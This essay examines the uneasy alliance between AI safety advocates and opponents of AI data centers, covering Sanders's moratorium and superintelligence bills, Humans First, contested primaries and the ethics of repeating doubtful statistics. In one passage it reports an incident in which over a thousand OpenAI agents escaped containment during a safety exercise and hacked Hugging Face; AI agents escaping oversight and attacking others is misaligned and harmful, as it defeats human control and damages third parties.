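Many AI safety advocates fear concentrated power too. Masley lists a permanent totalitarian world government, made possible by AI, among the main dangers. The movements conflict mostly over remedies. A publicly owned lab could share AI's benefits more fairly, but a misaligned superintelligence would be no safer for having been built there. Strict licensing might prevent a catastrophe but leave only the richest companies able to comply. A tax on computation fits both movements' concerns better, since it would raise public money and make large training runs more expensive.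 The tax would have to be large to slow companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Is AI useless or too capable?

AI safety advocates fear AI because it is capable and improving quickly. Many environmental critics think it produces little of value and therefore wastes electricity and water. Masley observes that people who fear extinction from AI and people who promote AI agree that it could become extremely capable.

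The skeptical view owes a lot to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper argues that a language model learns only the form of language, that is, which words tend to follow which. It has no access to what the words refer to, so it strings them together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning, because people naturally look for a speaker's intention behind fluent text. High scores on language tests therefore don't prove that a model understands anything.

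Bender and colleagues also wanted researchers to consider environmental harm first. They cited an estimate that one elaborate training process had emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. They asked whether people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to rising seas, should suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English-language models. This harm is much harder to justify if the models understand nothing.

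However, the paper does describe uses for language models. It discusses how they might improve captions for deaf people, and warns that extremists could use them to write recruitment messages.

The disagreement became public in 2023, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI research cited the paper. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected to the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports. The statement says the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and corporations that deploy it.

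Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* traces the paper's idea into left-wing magazines and social media, where it often becomes the claim that AI is just autocomplete. Bender has made strong versions of the claim too. She said in a lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*).

That claim is now untenable. A system that was right only by chance couldn't score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test or do a share of the research at the companies that build it. Masley also mentions that the US government once ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models because of their cybersecurity capabilities, which would make little sense if the models were useless.

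Whether models understand anything is harder to settle. Bender thinks that training on text alone can't lead to meaning even in principle, so better performance can't prove her wrong. Transformer's article argues that predicting text across millions of different cases probably forces a model to build some representation of the world, and adds that developers now also train models to work through problems step by step. But safety doesn't depend on who is right, because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

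*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a response to that article, cites polls and successful campaigns against data centers. These show that AI's critics are persuasive, but they don't measure what the models can do.

This disagreement affects which policies people support. Someone who expects the AI bubble to burst has little reason to want a treaty on superintelligence, or even tests for dangerous abilities. But not every environmental critic thinks AI is useless. The December 2025 letter from Food & Water Watch warned that AI could raise unemployment by up to 20 percent, which is unlikely unless AI can do useful work.

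The climate writer Bill McKibben shows that one person can share the concerns of both movements, doubting today's AI products while fearing what companies may build later. In *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, he supports a moratorium and calls AI's usefulness "still a very open question". A comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names him among the signers of a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

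### Who would object to a campus in the desert?

Suppose a company wants to build a 1 GW campus in a remote desert solely to train frontier models. New solar panels and batteries would supply all its power, and its cooling would evaporate almost no water. The company would pay full taxes and cover every cost it causes. County voters have read the contracts and approved the project.

Ratepayers would have no remaining grounds for complaint, and few people would live close enough to hear the cooling fans. The project would also meet NRDC's main condition, that developers supply their own new clean energy.

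AI safety advocates would have the strongest objection. By the estimate in the previous section, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations needs about 43 MW for 100 days. If the work could be spread perfectly across the whole campus, the run would take a little over four days. Most of these advocates would object to the training rather than the buildings, and might accept the same campus if it ran only models that had passed safety tests. Some might prefer it to a dozen smaller sites, since inspectors could find it easily.

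Some environmentalists would say that the clean power should go to something else, as Bender and colleagues argued in 2021. If the campus used 70 percent of its capacity on average, it would need about 6.1 TWh a year. Replacing average US grid power with that much clean electricity could avoid about 2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. This objection is strong if solar panels or grid equipment are scarce, but weak if nobody would have built the solar farm without the company's money.

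McKibben would accept data centers that bring their own new clean energy only if society first decided it wanted the technology. Members of the Stop Data Centers Coalition who doubt the industry can ever operate responsibly would probably oppose them even then.

Few deserts are empty, either. If the panels produced 30 percent of their maximum output on average and took up six acres per megawatt, the solar farm would cover about 14,000 acres, or 22 square miles. That is 16 times the area of OpenAI's Abilene site, before allowing for battery losses and short winter days. Conservationists might object to the loss of habitat. Some of the land could be sacred to Indigenous people, a concern that GreenLatinos raises about data centers in a statement published by Food & Water Watch. Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network are among the groups behind the proposed moratorium on tribal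 lands, according to the AI Now Institute.

Schneier and Sanders would presumably ask who owned the campus and who profited from it. Public ownership might satisfy them but wouldn't satisfy someone who fears the model itself.

If a 60 MW data center next to a school used gas turbines to run an old chatbot, residents and environmental justice groups would fight it, but AI safety advocates would have little reason to care. A single site can give all of them a reason to object. xAI's Colossus 2, for example, uses gas turbines, supports frontier AI work and belongs to a company founded by a billionaire.

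## Have AI safety advocates and data center opponents worked together?

AI safety advocates and data center opponents have worked together a few times, mostly through people who wanted support from both. Senator Bernie Sanders combined both groups' demands in one bill. Humans First, a group started by safety advocates, held protests with residents fighting data centers. But in a North Carolina primary, an AI safety group backed the opponent of a candidate who wanted to ban new AI data centers.

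### How Sanders came to support both causes

The idea of a national moratorium came from environmentalists. Food & Water Watch first called for one in October 2025, and its policy director, Mitch Jones, recalled that most people dismissed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*.

On November 18, Sanders interviewed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University. Both warned that AI could replace jobs and hurt working-class people most (The Hoya's *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy*). Sanders told CNN that Hinton expects AI to be smarter than people soon, so the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world no longer seemed so outrageous (Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI*).

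Four weeks after the Georgetown event, Sanders endorsed a national data center moratorium, probably the first member of Congress to do so. He cited jobs and children's development as his reasons (Davidson 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*).

Sanders already wanted to stop data center construction when he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and other researchers briefed him on superintelligence in early 2026, and he released a video of the meeting. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that a two-minute clip had gone viral. In *yams's Shortform*, yams was less impressed because views rose very quickly at first and then dropped off.

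Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill in late March. The bill's text, in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute organized that letter and the statement against superintelligence that the bill also quotes. The moratorium came from environmental groups, with many of the reasons for it coming from AI researchers. The researchers probably didn't change Sanders's mind about data centers, but he talked much more about extinction after meeting them.

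Senator Bernie Sanders kept working with AI safety advocates. In April, he held a panel at the Capitol with Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, AI researcher David Krueger and scientists who joined from China (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026)). Krueger wrote afterwards, in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, that hearing a senator speak so clearly about human extinction had confirmed his faith in principled politicians.

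In September, Sanders announced a second bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. He pointed to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is a cosponsor. Many safety advocates want this ban more than any other policy, so they have gained more from Sanders than the few quotations in his data center bill.

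### Humans First

In 2025, two leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and lobbying nonprofit, began talking with Joe Allen about a grassroots movement. Allen had covered AI for *War Room*, the show hosted by former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. He doubts that AI will destroy humanity but thought the warnings that it could were compelling enough to build a movement on. In January 2026, one of those leaders and a colleague set up the organization that became Humans First, and CAIS lent it money. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of what followed.

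The founders planned one coalition on the left and another on the right. CAIS staff asked other people in AI safety who could lead the conservatives, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer, who he knew could draw a crowd. Kremer had organized some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009 and later helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Safety advocates approached Kremer before data centers became the group's main issue.

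Humans First launched in March. At a meeting in a New York church hall, Allen represented the MAGA right, and one of the organizers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. A month later, Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organization led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and the right use different language and work in completely different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

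Transformer suggests another reason was that some of Trump's allies had attacked the group for its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds a lot of AI safety work. Allen quit over the split. The left-wing half was supposed to become a separate organization, but by August it had not announced a director, and the organizer who had led it was gone.

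In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Sanders's first bill also requires federal approval before release. Weeks before the letter, Humans First had decided that the two camps couldn't share an organization.

Humans First then turned to data centers. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported plans for rallies in at least 13 places on July 18.

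At the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched through heavy rain and wildfire smoke to the planned site of a data center for the cloud company CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, a local opponent, had helped organize the march after seeing an ad on Facebook. Some progressives had written to her beforehand, worried about the politics of Humans First. On the day of the march, a journalist told her about Kremer's part in January 6, and she said that her focus was on the data center. The protesters who spoke to Transformer included Democrats and Republicans, and none seemed to know much about Humans First except its name.

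Humans First gave these residents a date to protest and some publicity, but there is little sign that it changed their views about AI. Its position is also milder than the protests suggest. On what appears to be a test version of its website, Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation" and says it does not support a national data center moratorium, but does support each community's right to fight for transparency and a fair deal.

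That position is hard to reconcile with Kremer's reasons for protesting. The New Republic quotes her calling the data center protests "the most important fight of our lifetime" because of the danger of the technology itself. If the danger is that great, it makes little sense to let companies build the same data centers in towns that want them.

The group's funding has also led critics to call it "astroturf", a campaign that only pretends to come from ordinary people. CAIS received more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer. Most of that foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic. Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz, but she told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the CAIS loan, and she wouldn't say how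 large it was. The protesters in Kenilworth were plainly real, whoever paid for the organization, but publishing the size of the loan would make the accusation easier to answer.

### Where do the AI safety organizations stand?

CAIS indirectly founded Humans First, which is the most that any of the best-known AI safety organizations is known to have done to help data center opponents. Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy at CAIS, said in a personal capacity that both groups could support a focus on everyday Americans, which falls short of endorsing a halt to construction.

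MIRI's main goal is its proposed international agreement to limit AI training, which wouldn't necessarily close any data centers. In its March newsletter, MIRI welcomed a domestic bill on controlling AI but argued that countries also need to act together. The Future of Life Institute likewise calls in its statement for a ban on superintelligence rather than on data centers.

PauseAI US accepts anyone who agrees with its proposals, whatever their reasons. De Simone, its organizing director, told Transformer in late 2025 that the group must avoid becoming as partisan as the climate movement. Data center opponents who agree with its proposals could join, but it is less clear whether PauseAI would campaign for a construction moratorium. The same is true of Stop AI and ControlAI, two other groups that campaign against superintelligence.

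AI safety advocates often aim their own protests at AI companies. On March 21, about 200 people marched in San Francisco to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to a pause if every other major lab does the same. It was the largest AI safety protest in US history at the time; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25 people. The organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he had chosen a demand people inside the companies could support, rather than trying to attract the biggest possible crowd.

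Data center opponents can draw more people without a national campaign. In September 2025, hundreds came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than a hundred people spoke against a data center, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m. That turnout gives AI safety organizers a reason to want their help.

But joint protests can disappoint the people who attend them. In February, PauseAI organized one in Britain with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the event was mainly a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. He was willing to work with people he disagreed with, but didn't feel that the other group was cooperating with him.

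### The North Carolina primary

In March 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed, in the Democratic primary for North Carolina's fourth district. Foushee's supporters included a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is now a prominent AI safety advocate. A super PAC can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.

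The Nation (2026) reports that the Jobs and Democracy PAC, apparently the same group, spent over $1.6 million supporting Foushee in the last week of the race. Allam wanted a federal ban on new AI data centers and Foushee opposed one, but the ads never mentioned AI. The article describes the PAC as Anthropic's, and its writer works with Justice Democrats, which backed Allam. Anthropic had given $20 million to Carson's organization, Public First Action (not the polling firm Public First).

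This is the clearest case of conflict between the two sides. An AI safety group spent heavily, with money from a company that needs data centers, to help a candidate who opposed a ban on new ones. Carson may have had other reasons to prefer Foushee, such as her seat on a Democratic commission on AI. But Allam's supporters understandably felt that AI safety money had been used against them.

Later that month, the White House was promoting a plan for limited federal AI regulation that would also stop states from passing their own rules. Carson warned that relying on it was risky: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment." He was telling the administration that it might face much stricter regulation, which isn't the same as supporting Sanders's bill.

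Carson has spoken more warmly of allies on the right. He compared the cooperation between Kremer's network and progressive safety advocates to the French resistance, which united people with opposing ideologies, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*.

### Why Hashim called the foundations shaky

About a week after Sanders announced his first bill, Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, wrote in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* that AI safety was a "very junior partner" in the movement against AI. He thought a coalition might be the only way to get political attention for catastrophic risks, but that it needed to care about those risks as well as nearer ones, and that the foundations looked "shaky" so far.

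Hashim pointed to the primaries and to how the bill's two sponsors differ in emphasis. He expected Ocasio-Cortez to succeed Sanders as leader of the populist left, and wondered whether concern about extinction would survive the change. He also quoted Faiz Shakir, a Sanders adviser, who accused traditional AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people more committed to a pause. By contrast, Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about existential risk alienated some people in the labor movement.

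Sanders's September bill addresses part of Hashim's worry by putting superintelligence first. It is still unclear who comes after Sanders, although Casar's support means at least one leading progressive in the House has also taken up the issue.

The two camps have also agreed on a candidate. Sanders's outside group endorsed Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote a state AI law, for Congress (The New York Sun's *Bernie Sanders’s Outside Group Endorses Pro-AI Safety Candidate*). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June after an AI industry super PAC spent millions against him. Anthropic's money seems to have weakened his support among some progressives. A commenter on Hashim's article said many progressives they knew had liked Bores when OpenAI's money was against him but felt neutral once Anthropic's was behind him.

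### What happened in San Francisco?

Hashim's other example of conflict was in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. Wiener had written SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. One of his opponents was Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

Chakrabarti finished a distant third in the June primary and conceded the next day (Barmann, *Chakrabarti Concedes Race for SF's Congressional Seat*, 2026). In November, Wiener defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending for Wiener and $5 million for Chan (Zhou and Gilman, *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, 2026).

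This race is much weaker evidence of a conflict over AI than the one in North Carolina. *Establishment Dems Stave Off the Left in Key California Congressional Primaries* (Valdez, 2026) describes the primary as a contest between the party establishment and challengers who criticized its position on Israel. Wiener also had far more money than Chan and a long record in state politics, so he might well have won even if he had never written a bill about AI.

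Wiener will take his seat in January, when the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill expires. If its sponsors reintroduce it, he will have to decide whether to support a halt to data centers as well as rules for AI models.

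## Should AI safety advocates campaign against data centers?

Local victories over data centers hardly slow frontier AI and don't restrict any AI model, so the case for joining the campaigns is mostly political. Data center opponents can fill a hall and win a local vote, which AI safety advocates can seldom do. But by allying with them, safety advocates might lose some Republican support and their reputation for accuracy.

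They have four main options:

- Join the campaigns, including fights over particular sites.
- Support only measures that could slow frontier AI, such as a national pause with limits on chip exports.
- Talk with data center opponents about AI without endorsing their demands.
- Keep apart from the movement and correct its false claims.

Some of these go together. Masley does the last two and might accept the second.

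### Do safety advocates need the numbers?

Only about 200 people joined the AI safety march in San Francisco in March 2026, while Leading the Future, a group of super PACs backed by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who then led the left-wing side of Humans First, says that persuasion alone will never match that kind of money, so safety advocates need allies who already have some power. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, wants them to approach everyone with a complaint about AI, including parents and people who live near data centers. In a 2025 poll cited in the article, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so a campaign about existential risk alone would probably stay small.

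Alliances between groups with different worries can work. In 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, according to Understanding AI. Actors had gone on strike the year before, partly over digital copies of themselves, and they could support the bill without sharing anyone's views on superintelligence. But SB 1047 was about AI models, which were the safety advocates' own concern. In a data center campaign, safety advocates would be supporting someone else's cause, with no promise of help in return.

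In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argues that a popular movement is the wrong way to pursue AI safety. People join a movement for a specific demand and judge it by visible wins. They can see a company cancel a data center, but not a fall in the risk of extinction. The right demands also keep changing. A movement founded to stop training at the level of GPT-4 would have had to give up its main demand within a few years, and members tend to see that as betrayal. Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward easier causes, such as opposing technology companies in general. He prefers narrow groups like Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

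Some safety advocates also think they need politicians' understanding more than votes. The policies they believe would be enough, such as a strict limit on how many advanced chips a private person can own, are so drastic that politicians won't adopt them without a fairly accurate understanding of the danger. Protesters who are angry about water use can't give politicians that understanding. They might still get a politician to meet with safety advocates, and few politicians study a danger that no constituent has mentioned.

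Small groups sometimes get results too. In September 2025, two people went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. Four months later, a journalist asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company joined. He answered, "I think so." His answer doesn't commit Google to anything, but the two strikers helped bring it about.

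How much AI safety advocates gain from the number of data center opponents depends on whether those opponents stay involved after they win. *Understanding AI* expresses doubt that many will. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* gives more reason for hope, reporting that some communities have begun to object to what companies use data centers for. A survey of people from successful local campaigns could show how many later contacted a legislator about AI itself.

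### Why fight over buildings?

In *The data center bankshot*, Karpf makes a practical case for campaigning against data centers. Congress passes few laws and the White House sides with the industry, but a county board might listen. Karpf compares this to how people get faked pornographic images of themselves removed from the internet. A copyright complaint often works faster than a harassment complaint, even though copyright law wasn't meant for this.

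But voters have more direct ways to influence AI. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, though the governor vetoed it, and New York has an AI safety law. A voter with limited time could campaign for the next state bill instead of attending a zoning hearing.

Safety advocates could also combine the two by asking a county to add a clause to its data center ban that forbids companies from offering untested AI models there. The county almost certainly couldn't enforce the clause, but officials and voters would have to think about what an "untested model" is. If the clause went on the ballot, every voter would see it, even if it lost. Residents might reasonably object, because an unenforceable clause gives developers another reason to sue, and the county would have to pay for the lawyers.

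Writers on the left have had a similar argument about whether to campaign against data centers. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, calls a moratorium "a massive strategic blunder for the Left." She expects it to concentrate wealth further and move pollution to places with weaker rules, and she would regulate AI as a public utility. Aaron Regunberg argued for a moratorium in the same magazine. According to Jacobin's summary, he sees it not as the final goal but as the only leverage people have.

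The organizer Astra Taylor agrees with Regunberg. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she says she too likes the idea of democratic control, but people without money or access to the president need leverage to get it. She also thinks Buck treats AI as inevitable, when communities might prefer to keep it out of schools or management altogether. Buck's worry about where the pollution goes applies mainly to local and state bans. Taylor's reply depends on companies being willing to make concessions in return for permission to build.

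### What could the pressure buy?

Companies that can't build data centers might accept federal rules on AI models in exchange for an end to the bans. Sanders's moratorium bill would set up this bargain, since construction couldn't resume until Congress acted. Without such a law, the bargain is much harder to arrange.

A threat is useful in a negotiation only if whoever makes it can also withdraw it. Safety advocates can't promise OpenAI that a township in Michigan will approve its data center if the company agrees to outside testing. Congress could offer that trade by overriding local bans and regulating AI models in the same law. But residents would then lose their main protection in exchange for something other people wanted, and safety advocates who had joined their campaign and then supported the deal would have treated them badly.

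Companies can also settle with residents directly, since most voters in ARI's poll would accept a project on terms unrelated to AI models. Schneier and Sanders add that the Trump administration has signaled it may override state objections or use federal land. Both possibilities make it less likely that companies would have to offer safety rules.

Karpf describes how the pressure could work without any negotiation. Investors fund AI because they believe an enormous change is certain and close. Local opposition slows construction, which makes investors doubt this, and the financial bubble bursts. AI executives then lose much of their political power, and the public gets a better chance to set the rules.

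Technology stocks fell sharply two days after the November election, which is a little evidence that investors take notice. But the theory only works if there is a bubble, and companies paying rising prices for scarce chips in 2026 didn't seem to lack demand. A crash could still slow frontier AI even if the technology is as powerful as safety advocates fear, because companies need outside money to expand this fast. The existing chips would keep working, though, and the surviving companies could buy them cheaply.

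The pressure could also fade for non-political reasons. Schneier and Sanders think demand for data centers may fall as developers make models small enough to run on laptops and phones. A movement built around data centers would then lose its target while the models kept improving.

### Does the Sanders bill make a pause easier to imagine?

Before 2026, calls to halt AI development appeared mostly in open letters and at small protests. Once a senator proposes a halt in a bill, other politicians have to take a position on it. Some safety advocates hope the bill gets wide attention and then fails, so that policymakers in Washington get used to the idea of a pause without adopting a badly designed one.

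In Asterisk, Purser points out that a bill with no chance of passing can only have side effects, which are hard to predict. Such a bill could lead Democrats to write their own AI safety proposals, for example, but they might copy it unchanged instead of using it as a warning to companies.

So far the results are mixed. Sanders went on to propose a ban on superintelligence. But the pauses that governors have ordered or promised concern permits and power connections, so the idea that has become normal is pausing construction rather than AI development. Sanders's presentation of his bill may have contributed to this. Purser notes that Sanders's statement on it began with the environment and electricity costs and mentioned AI safety last, although the bill opens with warnings about AI.

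Some also hope that a pause of 6 to 12 months would leave the biggest decisions about AI to a more competent president. This is unlikely, because the bill can't become law while Trump is in office and so can't postpone decisions until he has left.

### Could blocking data centers backfire?

Stopping a single site delays frontier AI by a few hours at most, partly because the richest companies can outbid everyone else for computing power. Similarly, when housing is scarce, rents rise and the poorest tenants have to leave, while a billionaire just pays more. People who made this comparison a few years ago added that a company could use almost any large building as a data center. AI campuses now need enormous amounts of power and special cooling, so this is no longer true of them.

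*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, argues that people who support the movement because they fear extinction from AI are mistaken even if that fear is justified, because a shutdown in the United States would mostly move construction abroad. Companies have already used the shortage of American sites to justify putting large numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where American laws have less reach.

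Climate campaigners face a similar problem with natural gas. Blocking a pipeline helps the climate if wind power replaces the gas and hurts it if coal does. The effect of blocking data centers depends on how much construction other countries could absorb. They could easily take the projects that a few American towns refuse, but they couldn't quickly replace everything under construction in the United States.

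Masley admits that this case against the backlash could be "really wrong" if the protests led to a nationwide halt and export limits were tight enough to keep China from catching up. Masley thinks anything less would bring the downsides with almost none of the benefits.

For opposition to data centers to lead to an effective national pause, it would have to last until Trump leaves office in January 2029. Congress would then have to pass a real pause instead of a law on electricity bills, and the pause would need export controls that work. As an illustration, if each step had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of all three would be one in eight. A one-year national freeze might delay frontier AI by about 150 days. If safety advocates could raise the chance of such a freeze by just one percentage point, they would add 1.5 days to the expected delay, more than they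 would get from stopping several individual sites.

This favors working on the national law over fighting local projects, unless the local fights make the national law possible. Masley doubts that they will lead to such a law, while Taylor thinks they have already changed the political conversation.

### Would AI safety become a left-wing cause?

Safety advocates need votes from both parties more than most movements do, because many of them want a treaty above all, and the US Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority. Broad support also helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove it from a bill. Leicht says the pressure to remove it came largely through the conservatives Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn.

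Republicans have attacked the idea of a national moratorium. When Sanders first called for one, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, objected that it would block data centers "even if states want them" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* opens by accusing Sanders of wanting to stop people from generating wealth. Neither objection has much to do with whether companies should test dangerous models, so safety advocates who support the moratorium would have to argue about states' rights and wealth as well as AI.

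Some people on the left would welcome a closer link. Taylor hopes the data center fights will allow the Democratic Party to propose a jobs guarantee and tie AI to green energy. The Democratic Socialists of America have discussed local moratoria on their political education podcast. A Republican senator who likes the idea of testing AI models might be reluctant to join a coalition with that program.

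However, data centers are also unpopular among many Republican voters, and Republican politicians may come to oppose them too. The American Conservative's *The Politics of Data Center Opposition* predicts that few presidential candidates, if any, will defend data centers in 2028, though it says restrictions could harm the economy. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) notes that lawmakers in both parties have warned about the power of a handful of technology companies. Purser thinks a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing issue, but could also make Republicans think harder about how to govern AI.

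The risk therefore depends on who leads the campaign for a national pause in the next two years. If a few prominent Republicans sponsor one, safety advocates can support it with little risk. If every sponsor is a Democrat, safety advocates who support it may find it harder to get Republican votes for AI laws unrelated to data centers.

An alliance could also hurt the residents. Leicht argues that the 2025 vote went so well partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine, and that money from AI safety donors would have made that opposition easy to dismiss. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in an enormous data center planned for Utah, has already said he believes more than 90 percent of the protesters there came from elsewhere. He gave no evidence in the clip that Democracy Now! played, but developers could make that argument much more credibly if national AI safety groups paid to bus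 protesters in.

### Can politicians claim credit without regulating AI?

Masley asks readers to imagine one candidate who wants strict rules for AI companies to prevent a catastrophe and another who wants to ban data centers. Masley fears that voters would see the second as tougher on AI, even though companies could still build dangerous models under a ban. Public attention is limited, so a politician who has passed a moratorium may feel that the AI problem is dealt with, and a later proposal for rules on AI models would then seem unnecessary.

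The North Carolina primary suggests that some progressives already think this way. They saw the candidate who wanted to ban new data centers as the one standing up to AI companies, and they saw an AI safety group's money as industry money. The winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia also promised pauses without asking for limits on AI models.

Sanders is a counterexample, because he proposed the moratorium in March and the ban on superintelligence six months later. New York has both a data center pause and an AI safety law. One kind of law can make the other seem like a natural next step, especially if the same legislators work on both.

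To help settle which effect is stronger, researchers could tell half the people in a survey that their state had just paused data center construction, then ask everyone whether AI models should need government approval. If support were lower among those told about the pause, Masley's worry would be justified. Advocates can reduce the problem by insisting that any moratorium they support include rules for AI models.

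### Is it acceptable to use claims you doubt?

Suppose Food & Water Watch asks an AI safety group to sign its letter calling for a national moratorium. The letter includes the water figure of 18.5 million households, which is probably more than 30 times too high. The safety group wants the moratorium and thinks humanity's survival may depend on slowing AI. Should it sign?

Masley would say no, because safety advocates are asking people to believe an extraordinary claim and so need to be especially careful about more mundane ones. Anyone who catches them exaggerating how much water data centers use has a good reason to ignore their warnings about extinction. People who join because of a bad statistic may also reason badly about AI, or leave when they learn the truth.

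Masley also makes a broader argument, using the example of someone in the 1930s who hears about the discovery of the neutron and realizes that nuclear weapons are possible. If this person uses tricks to win supporters, people with other views will do the same. The public will split into hostile camps, each too attached to its own story to change course when the facts become known. The same could happen with AI, where even well-informed people disagree about what the danger is.

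The false claims can also make AI seem less dangerous. It is hard to believe both that chatbots waste huge amounts of energy producing nothing useful and that AI may soon be too powerful to control. Some people avoid AI because they think every prompt harms the environment, so they don't see how quickly the technology is improving.

Part of this argument has a good reply, because opponents have many true complaints, such as higher capacity prices in PJM and the secrecy of many deals, that a safety group could support without repeating anything false. The group could write its own letter instead of signing the existing one. Masley goes further and believes that people who understood all the costs and benefits would usually allow data centers. That may be true in many places, but Masley also calls the pollution in Memphis one of the biggest real problems that any recent data center has caused.

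The benefits of honesty are harder to show. One admiring reader of Masley's essay noted that however careful effective altruists are, people invent stories about them. Corrections may also change few minds. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that better information wins over only a few percent of people, because most opponents distrust the companies and their promises. If so, a safety group that corrects the water figure won't do the movement against data centers much harm, and it will build trust slowly.

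A person can also mislead without saying anything false. An advocate who goes to a zoning hearing because they worry about superintelligence, but talks only about noise, is hiding something the neighbors would probably want to know. Masley wants safety advocates to talk to opponents as they would to intelligent friends, which includes saying plainly what they believe. People who correct opponents' false claims should also correct the industry's, or residents will reasonably conclude that they are on the companies' side.

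Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads false claims about data centers, and says nobody senior in the field has ever asked for silence about the statistics. Masley's warning is therefore about what an alliance could lead to, not what safety groups do now.

### Could violence discredit everyone?

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. Many people on social media celebrated the attack. PauseAI condemned it and all other violence.

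Leicht had warned the year before that the public would judge all of AI safety by a movement's worst members. Research on protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when people see a clear difference between them. Leicht thinks that difference would be hard to establish in AI safety, where the same donors fund many of the organizations. Careless language makes it even harder to establish. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

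Data center campaigns carry a similar risk. The American Conservative writes that politicians may turn against data centers partly because supporters have to worry about someone shooting at their homes. If that view spread, people could attribute even a fair election result to intimidation.

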